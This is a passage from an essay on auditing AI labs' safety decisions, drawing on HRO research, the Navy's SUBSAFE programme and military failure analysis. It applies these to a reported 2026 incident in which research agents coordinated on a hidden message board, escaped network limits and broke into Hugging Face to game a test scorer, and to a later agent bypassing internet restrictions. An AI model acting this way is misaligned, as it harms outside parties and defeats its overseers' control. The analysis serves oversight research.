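In late 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed the roughly 7,000 staff of its Aviation Safety office about their safety culture. About a quarter responded. The FAA did not publish the results, but the press reported excerpts in 2020, and the National Academies worked from those reports.

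Nearly half of the respondents disagreed that the FAA based its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. Those who disagreed made up about 12% of the office. Another 75% did not answer, so the share of all staff who disagreed could be anywhere from about 12% to about 87%. Either extreme is unlikely, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about why people stayed silent. As with AIWI's survey of lab staff, people may be more likely to answer if they have a grievance and less likely if they are afraid.

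The hospital study had a response rate of 51%, so the same calculation for an evenly divided group gives a range of about 26% to 74%. Vogus and Sutcliffe reduced the uncertainty by checking that the nurses who replied resembled the others in age, experience and education. The check was sensible, but nurses of the same age and training can have very different opinions of their unit.

The FAA's staff also reported that aviation companies would take a dispute to the agency's senior leaders or to Congress if an employee seemed to be getting in their way. An auditor can test this claim by listing the disputes that companies escalated and checking how often the FAA's technical staff lost. The FAA later set up a confidential reporting system for the office, which had received about 400 reports by January 2022. Congress also required an annual survey.

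The National Academies recommend combining several methods. A survey is cheap and can be anonymous, but mostly captures surface impressions. Focus groups can explain the answers, though the people who attend may not be typical. Watching people at work and reading their documents takes longer and reveals more. A researcher who spends months inside an organisation learns the most, but few companies would accept the cost. The National Academies also advise management to take responsibility for the process, because employees may think that managers who hand it to a contractor are not serious. That advice suits an organisation trying to improve itself, but an auditor who has to judge the managers needs to control the questions and the raw answers.

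### Inspecting evidence instead of asking for opinions

The US Navy began its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, explained the programme to a congressional committee examining NASA's management after the loss of *Columbia*.

The Navy never established exactly why the submarine *Thresher* sank, but believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the inspection did not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were defective. The shipyard had a cheap test and an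 alarming result, yet the submarine went to sea with most of its joints uninspected. This looks like a decision failure in the sense used here.

SUBSAFE deliberately covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what lets it return to the surface. Within that boundary, the Navy certifies a submarine using objective quality evidence, meaning records that workers make and sign as they do the job, such as weld forms and pressure-test results. Without such evidence, the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. Anyone who later reopens a certified system has to create new records.

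The Navy's inspectors carry out two kinds of audit. In a certification audit, they examine the evidence for one submarine and inspect a sample of its equipment. In a functional audit, they examine an organisation that does the work, including its procedures and the work in progress. Three independent offices share control. One sets the technical requirements, another manages cost and schedule, and the third runs the audits. The official who approves a submarine for sea trials must first confirm that everyone concurs and deal with any dissenting opinions.

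Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified. It lost only one, the *Scorpion*, in 1968, with 99 men aboard. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large drop, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause, because the earlier average includes years when submarines were much cruder.

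Kroll and colleagues count the *Scorpion* as a ship covered by SUBSAFE and say it was lost after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Sullivan, however, said that it was not SUBSAFE-certified and that the programme would not have prevented its loss. Neither account changes the record of certified submarines. If Kroll and colleagues are right about the overhaul, the case also shows that an organisation can keep a strict standard and still send out a ship that has not met it.

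SUBSAFE itself went through something like the normalisation of deviance. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review group found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had set up an independent safety office in 1985, and its auditors helped find the problem. Staff now listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing at their annual training.

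This method would suit parts of a lab's work well. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests could not have begun without a signed record of a network check from that day. The method suits release decisions less well, because no test yet shows that a new model will behave well with millions of users in the way a pressure test shows whether a joint holds at a given depth. An auditor can demand evidence that the lab followed its release process, but has to judge the lab's conclusion by other means.

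### Ten questions for a lab

A lab could combine the two approaches by asking staff about their habits and then asking for a record that supports each answer. The following set of questions, two for each principle, is an illustration that nobody has validated.

| Principle | Question for staff | Evidence the auditor would request |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Before a test, do you list what must not happen? | Lists written before the test, for five tests of the auditor's choice |
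| | Do you report near misses that did no harm? | The past quarter's reports, compared with alerts from automated monitors |
| Reluctance to simplify | Do you consider several explanations for a surprising result? | Test logs that give rival explanations and the reason for choosing one |
| | Does anyone outside the team challenge the case for a release? | The challenger's comments, and any changes that followed |
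| Sensitivity to operations | Do you know which models are running internally and what they can access? | The lab's list, compared with its computing and network records |
| | Do the people who approve a release know how hard the testers tried? | The original results, beside the summary that the approvers read |
| Commitment to resilience | Could your team stop a training run tonight? | The time from alert to halt in the last unannounced drill |
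| | Do repairs after an incident work? | A rerun of the incident's conditions by someone who did not design the repair |
| Deference to expertise | Does a specialist's view prevail over a senior manager's when it should? | Messages and minutes from the three latest disagreements |
| | Could a junior colleague halt work without harming her career? | Records of past halts, and the later pay and promotions of those who called them |

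The most informative result may be a mismatch between staff's answers and the lab's drill records. If everyone says the team could stop a training run tonight but the last drill took nine hours, the auditor has learned about both the procedure and the staff's confidence in it. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the role as a formality, so an auditor who asks about an outside challenger should also ask what changed after the challenge.

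Averages can hide the answer an auditor most needs. In this invented example, the four managers and eight researchers on a lab's evaluation team rate three statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Managers' average | Researchers' average | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| We discuss what could go wrong before a test. | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| We talk about mistakes and learn from them. | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
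| The person who knows most about a problem decides what to do. | 6.75 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| All three | 6.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The managers believe that experts make the decisions, but the experts disagree. A report that gave only the team's overall average of 5.1 would hide this disagreement and cause no concern, because the average nursing unit scores about the same. If four of the eight researchers, with answers typical of the group, had not replied, the overall average would have risen to 5.5.

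Researchers have a check for this problem. Before averaging, Vogus and Sutcliffe tested whether nurses in the same unit gave similar answers, using a statistic called *r*_wg. For a single question, it compares the variance of the answers, *s*², with the variance that random answers would produce:

*r*_wg = 1 − *s*²/σ²

With seven equally likely answers, σ² = (7² − 1)/12 = 4. An *r*_wg of 1 means that everyone agrees, and survey researchers usually want at least 0.70 before they treat an average as the group's view. On the third statement, even if the managers and the researchers each agreed among themselves as closely as their averages allow, the team's answers would have a variance of about 2.8, giving *r*_wg ≈ 0.30. The auditor should therefore report the two groups separately. Research in hospitals has also found that front-line staff's perceptions correlate more closely with safety events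 than those of some other groups, which is a reason to take the researchers' lower scores seriously.

### The dispute over normal accidents

All these tools are based on the assumption that better habits make accidents less likely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled one, each failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

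HRO researchers reply that some organisations come close to managing it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises their argument that these organisations centralise their goals and training but leave decisions to the people on the spot. The paper also describes an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories by considering time. An accident may be inevitable in the long run but still lie far beyond the life of the system. If better habits reduce a plant's accident rate from one in 20 years to one in 200, the chance of an accident within ten years falls from about 39% to about 5%. The habits would therefore be worth having even if Perrow is right about the long run.

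According to the same reconciliation, when nothing goes wrong, people gradually drift away from written procedures towards whatever is more convenient. This does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination, which people no longer know how to achieve.

How far Perrow's argument applies to a lab depends on the decision. Good habits help most when there is still time to use them. A lab can usually tolerate pausing a training run for a week, so the coupling there is loose. But an AI agent with internet access can do damage before a person has read the first alert, and a lab cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

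The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation and so looked like a success for the HRO view. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he reported a series of near misses and argued that luck had played a part. He also showed that safety measures can create new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland while monitoring an early-warning radar in case an attack knocked it out. If the bomber had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the attack the flight was meant to detect.

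Sagan also found that military organisations had an interest in playing down their near misses, to outsiders and sometimes to themselves. An organisation that does this will rate itself highly on questionnaire items about learning from mistakes. Comparing staff's answers with automated alerts, as in the illustrative questions, reduces this problem, but only for events the monitors caught.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, objects that the organisations in the original research used well-understood technology. A carrier's crew launches and recovers aircraft many times a day, using equipment and procedures that the Navy has refined over decades, whereas AI lab staff discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety, since a machine can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident. She does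 not dismiss organisational measures, though, and her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) presents SUBSAFE as a success.

Arnold raises a similar doubt in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, which he describes as rough notes after about ten hours of reading. Power plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals repeat roughly the same tasks and mistakes soon show, whereas AI research gives slower and less clear feedback. He expects some principles to carry over, including tracking failures, auditing current practice and resisting oversimplification. He is less sure about deferring to expertise, because the person who knows most about designing a model may not think like someone trying to break it. He suspects that designing new aircraft or researching dangerous pathogens would be a closer parallel, but he had not found studies of either.

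Some work at labs resembles the original cases. Staff run tests, watch agents, answer alerts and shut things down, often many times a week, and they find out quickly about mistakes. The questionnaires should transfer best to these tasks. A decision to release a much more capable model is rare, and its consequences may take months to appear, so high scores from the people who make that decision are weaker evidence.

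Kroll and colleagues argue that culture influences which safety actions people see as possible and legitimate but does not ensure that anyone takes them, an objection that would apply even in a hospital. A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but that will do little to prevent a crash unless the airline has already decided to accept the resulting delay, rather than arguing about it each time.

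The questionnaires' focus on behaviour partly answers the objection. *Doing No Harm*, by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, describes safety culture in terms of actions and practices, and nurses completing the Safety Organizing Scale report what they do, not what they value. But five of the scale's nine statements are about discussing something, and none is about whether anyone stopped work. A lab could score well on all nine and still launch every model on schedule. To find out whether talk leads to action, an auditor would need records of past halts, including who called each one, who opposed it and how long it lasted.

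## Methods from military history, applied to a 2026 incident

Questionnaires and inspections can reveal a lab's weaknesses before an accident. After one, an auditor also has to work out where the organisation failed, a question that people who study military disasters have long worked on. Norman Dixon's *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* (1976) traces disasters to the personalities of commanders, while Eliot Cohen and John Gooch's *Military Misfortunes* (1990) traces them to how armies divide and coordinate their work.

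### Dixon's explanation of bad generals

Dixon was a psychologist at University College London who had served for ten years in the Royal Engineers. He studied British failures from the Crimean War to the airborne landing at Arnhem in 1944, and found that incompetent commanders tended to make the same mistakes:

- They underestimated the enemy and overestimated their own side.
- They rejected information that was unwelcome or contradicted what they already believed.
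- They neglected reconnaissance.
- They were too ready to find scapegoats after a setback.

His other symptoms included clinging to tradition, persisting with a plan despite strong evidence against it, avoiding decisions, preferring frontal attacks to surprise, suppressing bad news and blaming bad luck.

One of his cases was the fall of Singapore. In December 1941 the chief engineer, Ivan Simson, urged General Arthur Percival to build defences along the island's north shore. Percival refused because he thought they would be bad for morale. The Japanese crossed the strait from the north in February, and a week later Percival surrendered with about 80,000 troops.

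Dixon did not think such generals were stupid. He thought peacetime armies promoted people for obedience, tidiness and respect for rank. This suited officers with what psychologists call an authoritarian personality, who defer to superiors, look down on outsiders and dislike ambiguity. *A Book Review About Leadership* (Harihareswara, 2009) summarises Dixon's view that, under the stress of war, these officers did whatever had earned them rewards before. Some froze and waited for orders, and others ignored new information to appear decisive. Dixon also argued that many of them feared failure more than they hoped for success, so they treated a warning as a threat to their reputation.

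According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, he studied generals because a company board's bad decision may cost shareholders a lot of money, but a general's may lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. That contrast is less clear for AI labs, whose own safety frameworks cover risks of mass deaths.

Historians have good reasons to doubt Dixon's explanation. He diagnosed dead men from biographies and histories, so nobody can check his diagnoses with a psychological test. He did compare the failed commanders with ones he admired, but he chose both groups knowing how their battles had ended. Later research has also revised some of the history he relied on. Gary Sheffield, for instance, argues that the British army under Douglas Haig learned a great deal between the Somme in 1916 and its victories in 1918.

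The story of Arnhem has also changed. Before the landing, an intelligence officer named Brian Urquhart showed his general aerial photographs of German tanks near the drop zones. The general went ahead, and a doctor sent Urquhart on sick leave. Sebastian Ritchie, a historian at the Royal Air Force's historical branch, later identified a surviving photograph and argued that it showed older tanks from a training unit. If he is right, the general had weaker evidence than the story suggests, and the case is a less clear example of rejecting unwelcome information.

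### Cohen and Gooch's chart

Cohen and Gooch thought it was a mistake either to put the defeated commander on trial or to psychoanalyse him. In a modern army, a disaster usually needs several people at different levels to fail, and most of them may be competent. They distinguished three kinds of failure:

- **Failure to learn** means not absorbing lessons that recent experience has made available. In 1942 German submarines sank hundreds of ships off the American coasts. The US Navy had studied British equipment and tactics, but had not copied the organisation that pooled Britain's intelligence about submarines and used it to direct ships. It created an equivalent only in May 1943.
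- **Failure to anticipate** means not taking reasonable precautions against a danger that people could foresee. In 1973 Israeli intelligence thought that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles. Cohen and Gooch put as much weight on the army's lack of preparation for that forecast being wrong.
- **Failure to adapt** means not coping with events as they unfold. Their example was the British landing at Suvla Bay, in the Gallipoli campaign of 1915.

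An army that fails in two of these ways suffers an aggregate failure, but it can often recover if it can still adapt. The American Eighth Army recovered after Chinese forces defeated it in Korea in late 1950. An army that fails in all three ways at once, as the French did in 1940, is likely to collapse.

Their method has five steps:

1. Say what the failure was, and what would have turned it into a smaller setback.
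2. List the critical tasks that people did badly or left undone.
3. Examine what people did at each level of command, from the front line to the top.
4. Draw a chart with the tasks along one side and the levels along the other, and mark where each task failed and how badly.
5. Connect the marks to show how one failure led to another.

The chart makes it harder for an analyst to stop at the first person who made a mistake. If a junior officer missed a warning, the analyst still has to ask whether a superior should have noticed that no report had arrived.

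The two methods would lead to different questions about Suvla Bay. About 20,000 British troops landed against roughly 1,500 defenders, then stayed near the beach while Turkish reinforcements marched to the hills. The British commander at Suvla, Frederick Stopford, was 61, in poor health and had never led troops in battle. Dixon would ask why Stopford hesitated and how he got the post. Cohen and Gooch asked why his orders were so vague, and why his superior, Ian Hamilton, waited almost two days before stepping in. If Dixon is right, an army should choose its commanders differently, but Cohen and Gooch's explanation implies that a better general might have failed under the same arrangements.

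All of Cohen and Gooch's main cases are failures, so they cannot show that successful armies have fewer gaps in their charts. Early HRO research had the opposite bias, towards successes. An analyst who already knows the outcome can find a neglected task at almost any level. Cohen and Gooch's method can also make a commander's bad judgement look like everybody's fault.

Historians still disagree about the submarine campaign, for example. Michael Gannon, in *Operation Drumbeat* (1990), put much more of the blame on individual admirals. Clay Blair argued in 1996 that the US Navy had too few escort ships to protect coastal traffic earlier. If Blair is right, the main problem was a lack of ships, and the chart wrongly presents it as a failure of organisation.

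### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Neither method seems to have a published adaptation for AI labs. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case for trying them, because two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

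In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI intended most of the agents running on these models to work separately, and many to work without internet access. In May, some agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this several times before the attack.

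| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Unknown |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents that were taking a hacking test and using the message board. | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. |
| 5–6 July | The service had crashed, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. | They took it offline, closed the known security gaps and rebuilt it. |
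| 7 July | The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance. | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. |
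| 20–21 July | Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. | They told Hugging Face, and the next day the public. |
| 25 July | The investigation was continuing. | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used a new message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to make the test's automatic scorer pass them anyway. They had wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

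The most important gap is that responders knew on 27 June that agents were communicating through the service, but the leaders dealing with the crash on 5 July did not. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the old message board. Agents had a new one by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. If the leaders had known about the first board, they could have asked whether the agents could make another.

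This is another case of structural secrecy, and the categories that staff used may have contributed to it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. On 5 July, staff accordingly fixed the software and told its maker about the flaw, as they would after an attack by a human hacker. But the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and the company restarted them two days later.

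The advice of 27 June looks like a decision failure on the available evidence, though the on-call staff's reasons could change that verdict. In favour of the advice, the test was supposed to measure hacking, so some alarming network activity was normal, and nobody had reported damage outside OpenAI. But the responders knew that agents were communicating when the test required them to work alone, and were using a shared service to move through the network. They might have learned with a few messages that another team had seen forbidden internet access a month earlier. Stopping the test would have meant losing some time and computing power.

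Those reasons are not public. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside investigation could not supply this reasoning, because OpenAI had limited it to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators explained in detail why agents joined the attack, but not why people let the tests continue.

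OpenAI accepts some fault. Its technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post from the same day, OpenAI writes "should have" instead, and also admits weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings.

### An illustrative chart of the failure

The chart below applies Cohen and Gooch's method to the period before 20 July. It is an illustration based on public accounts, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators have endorsed it.

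| Level | Contain the agents | Pass on warnings | Stop or restart the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research teams | **Failed.** The tests ran without the usual safeguards or monitoring. Who decided this is unknown. | **Unknown.** A team saw warning signs in late May, but whom it told is not public. | **Unknown.** |
| On-call responders | Not their task until an alert came. | **Failed, here or one level up.** They identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders did not know about it on 5 July. | **Failed.** They advised on 27 June that a halt was not required. Their reasons are unknown. |
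| Leaders of the incident response | **Partly done.** Repairs closed the known gaps, but agents soon found others. | **Unknown.** What they told executives is not public. | **Failed.** The tests resumed on 7 July before they understood what the agents had been doing. Who approved this is unknown. |
| Executives and board | **Unknown.** | **Unknown.** | **Unknown.** |

Half of the twelve cells are unknown, including the whole bottom row. That row is not evidence that the executives did nothing wrong, or that they ignored a warning. An auditor with access to the company could fill in much of the chart from four records: the late-May team's messages, the 27 June incident ticket, the list of people who read it and the approval to resume testing. State investigators may also see some of these. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney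 general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

The known failures form a path. The warning from late May apparently did not reach the people who responded on 27 June, their discovery did not reach the leaders involved on 5 July, and those leaders then oversaw a repair that dealt with only part of the problem. The simplest way to interrupt this sequence would probably have been to attach the 27 June ticket to the request to restart testing. That would have brought the message board to the attention of the people deciding whether to restart, though it might not have prevented every incident of this kind, because training had already rewarded some agents for getting round restrictions.

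In Cohen and Gooch's terms, OpenAI failed to learn, because its own staff had seen the relevant behaviour in May and June. It also failed to anticipate. The creators of the hacking test had suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

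(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI already had the results, so counting the unsolved tasks beforehand would have taken little work. In May, when OpenAI accidentally gave agents tasks they could not complete, the agents had looked for forbidden routes. A large group of unsolved tasks was therefore a reason to watch the agents more closely, though the count would not have predicted an attack on another company.

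OpenAI had suitable monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it used them on many training runs and not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, but staff had improved the monitors using lessons from this attack, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar one. Fortune (2026) also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals.

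OpenAI did better at adapting, at least from 19 July, when it stopped the tests. Within a week it had shut down the model. Its failure was therefore closer to aggregate than catastrophic. The restart on 7 July could reasonably be called a failure to adapt too, so these labels depend heavily on where the analyst separates one event from the next.

Dixon's symptoms point to some of the same facts. OpenAI underestimated the agents when it resumed testing after two days of repairs, and leaving the monitors off resembles neglecting reconnaissance. OpenAI may also have blamed bad luck. Its report attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. But by the company's own timeline, agents had faced impossible tasks, persisted and left one another messages in mid-May.

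OpenAI's report blames no employee. This should make staff more willing to report future problems, but it also means the public cannot tell who was responsible for the restart.

Dixon's theory of personality cannot be tested on this incident. The responders' and leaders' characters are not public, and the gap between 27 June and 5 July could have misled a flexible leader as easily as a rigid one. The symptoms Dixon describes are a useful checklist, but the chart better shows an auditor which records to request.

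Both methods also depend on knowing what OpenAI had told the agents. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it used for the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone.

### The incident of 20 September

In its August report, OpenAI promised stronger barriers between its agents and the internet, wider monitoring and clearer rules about who could stop a run. An incident 25 days later tested these promises. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a training run in which OpenAI asked an agent to identify the writer of a blog post. The agent was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, and its search tool returned unrelated results. After several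 other attempts, it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Staff had expected the run to stop automatically when a monitor raised an alert, but it did not, which led to confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule probably covered this alert, in which case staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

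| | June and July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | Agents could not reach the internet or communicate with one another. | The agent could not reach the live internet. |
| First response to an alert | On-call staff let the test continue. | Staff stopped the run by hand after about two and a half hours. |
| Known effect outside OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and used other companies' services. | The agent sent questions to a chatbot. |
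| Wider pause | After the attack | Before any comparable harm |

OpenAI had learned to look for this kind of behaviour and to take it seriously. It stopped the run the same day and abandoned the model. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. OpenAI imposed this expensive pause although the incident had done little harm. It had presumably lifted at least part of the pause by 17 November, when it released GPT‑6.2 Astra.

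OpenAI had not yet fixed two of the weaknesses that the August report described. The first was that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, relied on the assumption that an agent had no route to the internet. The safety case also relied on monitoring to detect any agent that got through, and the monitoring held up better than the assumption. The second weakness was uncertainty about who should stop a run, which OpenAI had promised to remove by clarifying "decision rights".

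The September incident is stronger evidence that OpenAI failed to learn about decision-making than that it failed to learn about security. Twenty-five days is a short time to rebuild a company's research systems, and OpenAI had said that the work was still under way, but telling staff who may stop a run takes much less time. An unannounced drill would show whether decision-making has improved.

OpenAI also reported that its reward system had already penalised this behaviour. OpenAI therefore cannot assume that penalising a behaviour in training will make barriers and alarms unnecessary.

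### After-action reviews

Cohen and Gooch's method suits a major disaster, since it may take months to apply. The after-action review is a much quicker method for everyday use. The US Army developed it in the 1970s for training exercises, and many hospitals, fire services and companies now use a version of it. Soon after an event, the people who took part discuss four questions:

- What did we expect to happen?
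- What happened?
- Why was there a difference?
- What should we keep doing, and what should we change?

Participants start by establishing the facts, because people in different places will have seen different things. A facilitator usually keeps the discussion on what the group did, and junior members are free to correct senior ones. The group then assigns each change to someone, because otherwise the meeting may have little effect.

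There is reasonably good evidence that such reviews improve performance. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants in all, in a meta-analysis published in 2013. They measured the effect of a debrief with the statistic *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation:

*d* = (debriefed average − comparison average) / standard deviation

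They found an average *d* of 0.67. If scores follow a normal curve, the average participant who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those who did not. A 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found a slightly larger average effect of 0.79, which raises that figure to about 79%.

These results probably overstate the benefit to a lab. Many of the studies were small, averaging about 46 participants per sample in the first analysis, and researchers are more likely to publish small studies when the results are positive. Most also measured tasks that people soon repeated, such as simulated flights or medical emergencies. As with the HRO questionnaires, the results therefore apply better to a lab's routine tests than to its rare release decisions.

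The two days between the crash of OpenAI's service and the restart of its tests would have been a good time for an after-action review. Participants would first have said what was supposed to happen, which was that agents could not communicate or take over the service. To establish properly what did happen, they would have needed someone who had worked on the 27 June alert. The choice of participants matters as much as the questions, because a review that included only the people repairing the software might well have missed the message board.

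Labs also need to record minor incidents so that they know whom to invite. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents in depth, preferably with independent researchers. A lab could give every logged incident a short after-action review and reserve the full chart for the few that could have caused serious harm.

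### Military red teams

An after-action review examines an event afterwards, whereas a red team challenges a plan before anyone carries it out. The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which one group played the Soviet side. In some armies, red teams also look for weak assumptions in their own commanders' plans. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The US Army opened a school for red-team staff in 2004.

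In AI labs, red teaming usually means attacking a model or a computer system to find its faults. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face attack includes using its own models to attack its research systems continuously, which could find security gaps like those of July and September. A military red team would also look for faults in the plan for using the system. Before 7 July, it might have asked what OpenAI would do if the agents started communicating again, and who would have to be told.

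Finding a weakness achieves little if leaders can dismiss the finding. In 2002, the American military held a large war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy commander, used motorcycle couriers to avoid electronic surveillance, then launched a surprise attack that sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do, and he gave up his command in protest.

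Refloating the fleet was sensible because thousands of people had come to practise other things, and the exercise could not end after a few days. It was harder to justify restricting Van Riper's side and then treating the American victory as evidence for the new methods of fighting.

A lab could make the same mistake by weakening a red team's scenario until its safeguards pass. There is much less evidence about red teams than about debriefs, and a red team, like a devil's advocate, can become a formality. An auditor should therefore compare the red team's original scenario with the one the lab finally tested, find out who asked for each change, and check whether the team's findings delayed any launch or restart.

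## How a lab's incentives differ from those of a hierarchy

Most methods for auditing decisions come from armies, navies, nuclear plants and hospitals, where rank, licences and rules govern much of what people do. Labs have managers and rules too, but their staff have different incentives, so a question designed to reveal fear of a superior officer may reveal little about a researcher who could join a rival lab next month.

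The table compares typical cases, and each column has exceptions.

| | Armies | Regulated operators, such as airlines and nuclear plants | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets promoted | Officers whose superiors rate them highly | People with licences, experience and a clean record | People whose work visibly helps the company's models and products |
| What happens to those who fail | Removal was common in the Second World War and has been rare since Vietnam | They may lose a licence, or a regulator may close the plant | Usually nothing that outsiders can see |
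| How easily staff can leave | Seldom before their term ends | With notice, though few employers need the same skills | Within weeks, often to a rival |
| Who bears the harm | Soldiers and civilians | Staff, passengers and neighbours | Mostly people outside the company |
| How often reality tests the organisation | Rarely, apart from exercises | Daily for small faults, rarely for disasters | Daily for products, rarely for the gravest risks |
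| Whose orders stick | The commander's | The shift supervisor's and the regulator's | The founders' or chief executive's, as long as the staff stay |

### Removing commanders who fail

Dixon blamed bad generals on the habits that peacetime armies reward. Thomas Ricks, a longtime military journalist, argued in *The Generals* (2012) that the US Army fought well in the Second World War partly because it quickly removed generals who failed.

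George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, removed 600 officers before the United States sent troops overseas, according to Hudson Institute's *What is strategy, after all?*, a book review. The Navy removed a third of its submarine commanders in 1942. Senior commanders usually had a few months to succeed. Thomas Ricks counted 155 officers who led army divisions in combat, of whom 16, about one in ten, lost their commands for cause, according to MPR News' *Thomas Ricks on the military's culture of mediocrity* (2012).

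Removal did not have to end a general's career. Isegoria's *General Failure* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Ricks names three generals who received another post and, to varying extents, redeemed themselves. A superior who knows that removal will not ruin an officer can act sooner and on weaker evidence.

In WFDD's *tracing military failures holding generals accountable*, Ricks says the Army removed fewer commanders in Korea and accountability "collapsed" in Vietnam. The decline was uneven. Matthew Ridgway removed many officers, as Marshall had, after taking over the Eighth Army in Korea in late December 1950. The Wilson Quarterly's *Failure to Lead* lists the post-war army's size and growing bureaucracy among the reasons for the later change. According to Ricks, by 2012 the Army had removed no generals for ineffectiveness in combat in Iraq or Afghanistan.

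The Army removed fewer generals during the decades when its wars went worse, but that does not prove that one caused the other. The wars in Vietnam and Iraq often had no front line, so a superior could not easily tell within a few months whether a general was failing.

Quick removal can also hide a fault in the organisation. Many submarine commanders in 1942 fired torpedoes that ran too deep or failed to explode, and the Navy did not fully correct these defects until late 1943. Judging commanders by results made it easier to blame the crews. Some of the men the Navy removed may have been too timid, but others may have lost their commands because of faulty equipment.

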